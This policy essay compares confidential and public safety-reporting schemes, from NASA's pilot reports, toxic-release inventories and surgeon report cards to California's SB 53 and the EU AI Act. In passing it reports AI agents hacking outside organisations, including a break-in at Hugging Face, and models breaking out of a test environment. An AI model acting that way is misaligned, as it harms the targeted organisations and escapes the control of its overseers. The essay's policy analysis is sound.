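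The two sides compromised on a waiver close to today's. It covers only the person who files and excludes people with a recent violation. The compromise sensibly limits the harm to deterrence by keeping the penalty for deliberate violations, which a pilot can weigh in advance. It might still make some pilots a little less careful.

The evidence on how much each protection matters is rough. The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971 and withdrew immunity after about a year. Reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme. But those reports went directly to the FAA, which enforces the rules, rather than to NASA. When the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, with NASA still receiving the reports, the system survived and grew. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with a violation, so many people must file for reasons other than immunity. The evidence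 therefore supports Reynard's view that confidentiality matters more than immunity, although nobody has run the system without any waiver.

On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalised an order that gives a different kind of confidentiality to material that companies and other organisations volunteer to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the FAA will generally withhold this material from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but may publish it in anonymous or combined form. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. The order is closer to bank supervision than to ASRS because it protects companies from the public but not from the regulator.

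### What pilots' reports cannot measure

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Part of the growth comes from easier filing and from airlines that forward reports from their internal programmes. The 1979 compromise may also have contributed, since each crew member now has to file separately to qualify for the waiver.

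These totals can't show whether flying has become more dangerous. NASA's *ASRS* warns readers not to treat voluntary reports as a representative sample of what happens in the air. If pilots make 1,000 mistakes in one year and report 10% of them, NASA gets 100 reports. If they make 800 the next year and report 15%, it gets 120, even though pilots made fewer mistakes. Actual reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

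NASA also does not know how accurate each report is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify what pilots tell it, and Reynard wrote that the rules forbid analysts to check an account with anyone else. Still, pilots have little reason to lie, because the waiver depends on filing a report, not on its contents, and the FAA never sees who wrote it. By the mid-1990s, more than 70% of reports included an admission of human error. But pilots can misremember a frightening moment, and they may not recognize their own part in it.

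An AI company would struggle to get the same protection as a pilot. Few developers train the most capable models, so a regulator could probably guess which one had written an anonymous incident report from the technical details alone. An individual employee of a large developer could stay anonymous more easily, and is also more like a pilot, who can report a mistake without having to answer to shareholders for it.

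### What factories must publish

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed a law to tell Americans which dangerous chemicals their local factories used and released. The law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes every year.

In general, a factory in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. The thresholds are much lower for some chemicals that persist in the environment. The factory states how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, and how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Anyone can look up a factory by name. The inventory sets no limit on emissions, so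 any further consequences a factory faces for reporting honestly come mainly from the people who read the report.

The EPA can fine a factory for failing to report, but the law does not require the factory to measure anything. The factory may use data it already has or make a reasonable estimate. One method the National Academies describes is to subtract the amount of a chemical in the factory's products from the amount it bought. If a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent and estimates that its products contain 970,000, it will report a release of 30,000 pounds. A 1% error in the product estimate would change that figure by 9,700 pounds, or about a third. Nuclear inspectors use similar arithmetic to look for missing plutonium and have the same problem when the quantities are large. A factory with a poor but defensible estimate has probably broken no rule, like an AI developer that accurately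 reports a weak test.

### Whether emissions fell as much as factories reported

Reported releases of the chemicals that the inventory has covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 2000. A factory can report much lower releases while polluting as much, or nearly as much, as before, so this fall is weaker evidence that publicity works than supporters of public disclosure often claim. The factory can switch to an estimation method that gives a lower figure, or reduce its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold. Suppose a factory uses 11,000 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 2,000. If it cuts both by 10%, it uses 9,900 pounds and no longer has to report. Its reported releases fall by 2,000 pounds, although its actual releases fell by only 200. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, titled a 1990 study of the first reported declines *Phantom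 Reductions*.

In one of two tests in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as the factories had reported.

This is a warning sign but not proof of false reporting, because monitors measure a chemical from all sources. If factories produce 40% of the benzene in a town's air and traffic produces the rest, factories that actually halve their emissions will reduce the concentration by only 20%. Wind and the distance to the nearest monitor also affect the reading.

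De Marchi and Hamilton then looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, about 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. This pattern, called Benford's law, arises because a quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends longer at numbers that start with 1. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce the pattern. The researchers applied the test to chemicals whose monitored concentrations had a similar pattern, with each higher first digit less common than the one before.

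The reported figures for lead and nitric acid failed the digit test, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that factories were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show whether the figures were too low or too high, or whether anyone meant to deceive. The EPA also lets factories give a range for some small releases, and a database that records the midpoint of "11 to 499 pounds" as 250 will contain too many figures that begin with 2.

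Some errors clearly overstate releases. NACWA, which represents American sewage utilities, found that factories often reported acids, including nitric acid, as releases when they had used them to neutralise waste and should have entered zero. Those errors concerned wastewater, so they don't explain the odd figures for nitric acid in the air, but they show how easily a factory can misread the form. ProPublica, a news organisation, once sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. The alarm came from data that factories had reported to the EPA, and it was false. A company that wanted to look clean would be unlikely to exaggerate its own emissions, so carelessness better explains such cases.

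The first digits in the inventory as a whole do follow Benford's law, which suggests that errors and invention are not widespread. The reports may also have improved. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found progress on lead, one of the two chemicals that had failed the test, although it calls the improvement a puzzle. But while the digit test is good at finding sloppy figures, it is poor at finding consistent understatement. A factory that reported exactly half of its true emissions every year would probably pass, because halving every number in a set that follows Benford's law leaves the pattern intact.

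### Effects on safety and pollution

Bond argued in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that pilots reported to NASA. But at least some reports led to changes. One pilot, cleared to descend to 3,500 feet while approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night, asked the controller at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures there after NASA passed on the warning. Pilots' reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight. The system's drawback was that violations went unpunished. Bond could count those violations, but NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that the system has prevented.

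Publicity gave factory managers a reason to reduce the published number. Hamilton found in a 1995 study that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the inventory in 1989. In 1997, the economists Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later reported larger cuts in emissions than others in their industries. Some of these cuts were surely real, since companies did replace solvents and install better equipment, partly because stricter air pollution laws in the 1990s forced many of them to. But Konar and Cohen measured the cuts with the same self-reported figures that investors had reacted to, so their study can't fully separate cleaner factories from more favourable estimates.

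Surgeons in New York faced a similar temptation. Around 1990 the state began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, while the unadjusted rate fell by about a fifth, from 3.5% to 2.8%. Green and Wintfeld found in 1995 that hospitals had begun to record far more risk factors. In two years, the share of patients with reported kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, and the share with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%. Extra risk factors make a surgeon's results look better because they raise the number of deaths the formula predicts. Some hospitals may just have started filling in the forms properly. Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, and Dranove and colleagues found in 2003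 that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had led to such selection and to worse outcomes for sicker patients. Other researchers found no loss of access in New York, so the size of the effect is disputed.

Confidentiality and immunity brought American aviation many more reports, and probably frank ones, but regulators gave up some enforcement and the reports don't measure how often things go wrong. Compulsory publication let the public compare pollution figures for every large factory and put pressure on the worst polluters, but that pressure also rewarded managers for finding a lower estimate. Unlike pilots, factories and surgeons gain by making their reports look better than the truth, and so does an AI developer whose test scores determine when it can release a model.

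## California's law: public frameworks and confidential risk reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish some of their safety information and report the rest to the state in confidence. It is the main American example of such a mixed system.

### Who must report, and to whom

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 58 days. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with their affiliates.

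The reports concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

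| Material | Who must produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public, except for redactions |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summary of a new model's risk assessments | Large developers | The public, except for redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | State emergency officials who need to know |
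| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | State emergency officials, who may pass it to other parts of government |

A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold has to publish only facts such as a new model's release date, languages and intended uses. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without publishing anything about its dangers. The law would still require it to report incidents and forbid it to lie about catastrophic risk, but the clause that sets fines covers only large developers.

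A large developer's framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using the company's own models internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic and is then legally required to keep those promises. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

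When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. The law does not require details of elicitation, so a summary can comply without showing how hard the staff tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

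Both kinds of report are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reasoning is closer to the reason for hiding the positions of a nuclear plant's alarms than to Prescott's argument that secrecy makes banks more candid.

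Legislators originally intended to make the internal-use assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the move to confidential reporting among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, has called this omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

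Confidentiality may encourage candour, whatever the Legislature's reason for it. Developers also risk little by being honest with the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 gives it no power to delay a model or demand better safeguards. But the Act also doesn't let the office inspect a developer's computers or question its staff, so it would have trouble catching a false summary.

The developer also has some control over how much it reports. It must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that carries out fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. Its framework limits this control only if the developer has promised in it to assess internal models at particular times or in particular ways.

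The office and the attorney general may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. The law does not extend this permission to internal-use summaries. From January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out much of the technical detail to avoid identifying them.

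### Redactions and trade secrets

A developer may redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Two weeks before California enacted SB 53, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that trade secret exemptions could leave the public with documents that revealed little about safety. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it private and would lose a commercial advantage if competitors learned it. Even the fact that a developer is working on a certain capability might qualify. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they understood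 the basic idea, it could lawfully remove the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

Companies might also redact information that isn't a trade secret. It is often unclear whether something qualifies until a court rules on it, and until then a developer can treat every doubtful case as a trade secret. Hattingh compared SB 53 with bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan and found that only California's did not let the attorney general request the unredacted framework. California's attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, which may be why the developer has to keep it. But the attorney general has little basis for suing over a redaction without knowing what it covers.

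Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar companies from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. The second would require companies to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them and, after hearing a company's objections, require it to publish a fuller version. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge companies' secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

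He also argued that states should make these changes early. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected data a pesticide maker submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after a new law withdrew that promise. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and protected tobacco companies' lists of ingredients, although no state had explicitly promised to keep them secret. The longer AI developers can redact whatever they consider a trade secret, the stronger their claim to compensation if California changes the rule.

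The industry argues that without the exemption, competitors could copy methods that were expensive to develop. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets, and Wiener told the Assembly committee that developers would publish their frameworks in redacted form to protect intellectual property. The exemption may also benefit safety, because a company that had to disclose every new testing method would have less reason to invent one.

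Stricter rules on redaction would probably achieve little by themselves, because SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but no minimum level of detail. A developer can more easily leave information out of the framework than redact it. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing, and the developer has to give a reason for it. If California let officials challenge redactions without also setting a minimum level of detail, some companies would write less.

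### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to published statements, so it appears to cover the confidential reports too. The law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances.

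The exception might protect the hypothetical developer whose model scored 40% on a quick hacking test but would have scored 70% on a thorough one. If the staff had measured both figures and published only the lower one, the statement would probably be misleading and the exception wouldn't help. If they had run only the quick test and believed the result, they would have a good defence. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that stopping there was unreasonable, and the law sets no standard for how thoroughly developers must elicit a model's capabilities.

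The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the same example, reporting the true score would have cost the developer $200 million in delay and safeguards, so a $1 million fine would not deter a false report even if the developer were certain to be caught. Most of the deterrent has to come from embarrassment, lost customers and the threat of stricter laws, and a false confidential report is unlikely to lead to these unless the attorney general sues or somebody leaks the report.

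ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Journalists can do little to verify the confidential risk reports because they aren't allowed to see them, which leaves whistleblowers as the main check on those reports.

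The Act's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

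Late amendments narrowed this group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators removed contractors, although outside specialists sometimes know exactly how well a developer tested its model. The special protections also exclude engineers who train models but have no responsibility for risk, so they have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Act does not protect disclosures to the press.

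### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice used the public disclosures required by SB 53 to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

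OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had explained in the model's system card that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement because it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

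Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability high, which a developer trying to understate the danger would have avoided. But its lower estimate of the model's autonomy exempted it from the extra safeguards. Outsiders could see that the exemption depended on this estimate by comparing the framework with the system card. To check whether the estimate was sound, they would have needed the records of the indirect tests and the experts' comments on them.

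The second complaint concerned missing results. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for every category. The Midas Project pointed out in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

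OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. OpenAI describes that framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer one as a public document that applies parts of the older framework to particular legal duties. The Midas Project replied that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

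This complaint is harder for OpenAI to answer than the first. SB 53 requires a large developer to carry out the assessments in its framework and publish a summary of the results. OpenAI seems either to have broken its promise to assign the tiers or to have assigned them privately and published an incomplete report. Its best defence is that the assessments under the older framework serve the same purpose, but that defence is weak for a category the older framework leaves out.

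A spokesperson for the attorney general told Fortune in February that the office could not confirm or deny any investigation, so one could be under way without the public knowing. Even if a court counted each missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum fine for three releases and four categories would be $12 million.

### Whether publication rewards vague promises

Neither complaint would have been possible if OpenAI had given its framework only to a regulator. The Midas Project had no inside information and didn't test the models. It read OpenAI's published promises and looked for evidence that the company had kept them. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it reveals broken promises rather than understated capabilities, because a developer that followed a weak test procedure exactly would pass.

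The check also works best against companies that make precise promises. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards if a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and another promises to add "appropriate" safeguards if its experts see a significant risk. Both models solve 64 tasks, and both companies release them without extra protection. Anyone who reads the first company's system card can show that it broke its promise, but the second company can reply that its experts saw no significant risk. The first company therefore has a legal incentive to make its framework vaguer.

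Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as very low because companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them and be honest about it. A company with a precise framework can't weaken it unnoticed, since it must publish the change and give a reason. But it can make the change shortly before releasing a model that would have broken the old rule. Critics might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't have broken a promise.

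*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a statute could still require each company to choose its own measurable threshold and update it when the tests improve.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi (2026) and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how much detail to require among the choices California still faces. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.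 But ARI describes the present law more accurately, because a power to sue does little to verify companies' claims if the state has no routine way to find out which companies to sue. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, a sign that few people have the expertise that both regulators and developers want.

### Who sees the reports in New York and Illinois

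New York's RAISE Act also combines published frameworks with reports to the state. It assigns oversight to the Department of Financial Services, whose staff already handle confidential information from banks. The version of the bill that Hattingh examined in September 2025, before it became law, allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request unredacted frameworks.

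*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare what a developer had told different governments, which would make inconsistent reports riskier for the developer. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, which could make developers more guarded.

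Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which adds the auditor as a reader alongside officials and the public. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. An auditor with access to internal records could settle questions that the Midas Project couldn't, such as whether OpenAI had assigned risk tiers and kept them private.

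However, auditors may be reluctant to find fault with a client. Under the earlier Illinois bill that Hattingh studied, developers would have chosen their own auditors, and he doubted they would have the interest or expertise to challenge a doubtful redaction. An audit against the company's own framework also has the same weakness as a public check, because vague promises are easy to comply with.

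### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, a California law, SB 813, created a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models. A companion law, AB 1405, set up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to implement both laws quickly and asked experts to recommend further changes. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

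The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting each company decide what to promise. Companies would undergo independent testing while training, developing and deploying a model, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

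Baseline standards would give companies less reason to write vague frameworks, because leaving a duty out would no longer exempt them from it. Independent testers with enough time and access could find a capability that the developer's own staff had missed or played down. But the power to order a shutdown would also give developers less reason to report an alarming internal model honestly, so the state would need independent testers partly to counter that incentive.

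The proposals need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

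## Confidential reports to governments in Europe, Britain and Washington

California's emergency office receives confidential summaries from AI developers but has no power to inspect the developers. The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, receives much longer reports and can test the models itself. The US federal government required developers to send it test results from early 2024 until January 2025. American and British officials now test new models by agreement with the developers.

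### What European officials receive

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can comply by following the safety chapter of the code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote it for about five to 15 developers but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

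The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The AI Act still applies to these companies if they offer covered models in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they comply. Officials may therefore have to ask them for details that signatories send automatically.

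| Material | When the AI Office gets it | What the code requires signatories to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| Model report | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A summary, on the same condition |
| First report of a serious incident | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
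| Detailed records of tests, safeguards and the model's design | On request | Nothing |

The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. A vague promise of "appropriate" safeguards, which California's law seems to allow, would not be enough. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next level. If it predicts early 2027 and reports in 2028 that none of its models has come close, officials can ask why.

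In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It must allow a safety margin for error, including the possibility that its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. It must report all test results, favorable or not, that help officials understand the risks, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

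These samples could help in the case of the hypothetical developer whose model scored 40% on a quick hacking test but would have scored 70% on a thorough one. An experienced official could see from them that the staff had used a short prompt and no tools. The official wouldn't know that a thorough test would have produced 70%, but would have good reason to demand one.

Five samples are enough to catch only fairly common faults. Suppose a software bug stopped the model from finishing 20 of the 100 hacking tasks, and the staff counted these as failures. Five randomly chosen tasks would include at least one of the 20 about 68% of the time, and a random sample of 20 would do so more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and that possibility may itself make testers more careful. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that employees tend to work better when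 they expect an audit. But the developer draws the samples, so officials have to trust that it chose them at random.

Signatories must send the AI Office unredacted versions, except where national security laws require them to edit the model report. The office does not approve models before release. A company it considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. People could then use a model for three weeks before officials saw all its test results.

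The code requires independent outside evaluators to test each model, which gives officials another source of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company is exempt if it has shown that the model is comparable in safety to an earlier one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, although the company has to justify using it. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly how much access they received, so officials don't have to rely on the company's description.

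### Who else may read the European reports

The public gets much less information than regulators do. A signatory may leave sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken its safeguards, out of its published summaries, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. California's SB 53 already requires the large developers it covers to publish frameworks and test summaries, which Europeans can read online, so the gap mainly affects companies that the American laws don't cover.

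The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, investigations and public security, and to ask only for information they strictly need. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. Like California's law, the Act justifies secrecy mainly on the grounds that disclosure could do harm, rather than that secrecy encourages candour.

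The drafters considered candour in the rules on incidents, adding that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it is much weaker than the FAA's promise to pilots, because the Commission can still fine a company for the failure it reported. The code also gives companies little time to prepare a careful defence. It has ten days to send a first report if someone has died, five if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, and only two if it badly disrupted critical infrastructure.

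### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers, which include corrective orders and fines, took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Chinese-language news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

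The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company can be fined for giving misleading answers as well as for breaking the safety rules. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. If reporting the true 70% score would cost that developer $200 million, the maximum fine alone would make honest reporting cheaper whenever the chance of exposure was above one in three. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

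The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Officials asked some leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, which helps explain why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) counted dozens of recipients. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

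The Commission also made its threats more explicit. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but officials judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The documents may have been accurate but incomplete, so the requests aren't evidence that either company lied. They do suggest that a promise of confidentiality was not enough to get officials everything they wanted, and that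 they needed the power to ask again. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers would be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders also know least about. Signatories of the code have promised to assess risks during development too, but a voluntary promise probably can't give the Commission powers it lacks under the Act.

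The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. If ten developers each released four models a year, the office would receive 40 full reports, plus updates and incident reports, and each full report could cover dozens of tests. Officials would have to choose a few to examine closely. Under Prescott's advice on auditing, they would start with developers that report weak capabilities, but the first investigation concerns two companies whose incidents were already in the news.

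Officials can also learn about problems from sources other than developers' own reports. The AI Office has opened one channel for public complaints, another for companies that build products on a developer's model, and a confidential one for people who work with AI developers and want to report a violation. An employee who knows about an unreported test could be more useful to officials than a longer report from the company. It is too early to tell how many people will come forward.

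### The American reporting duty that ended in 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect safety information from AI developers. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. Commerce began requiring reports in early 2024.

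The duty applied to companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, which gave officials a rough way to notice a developer that failed to report a model.

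The order required officials to write guidance on how to test models. Until they did, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run. A company that ran fewer tests therefore had less to report, as under SB 53's rule on internal-use assessments.

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it was doing any of the covered work or expected to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, and it had already tested the questions in a pilot survey.

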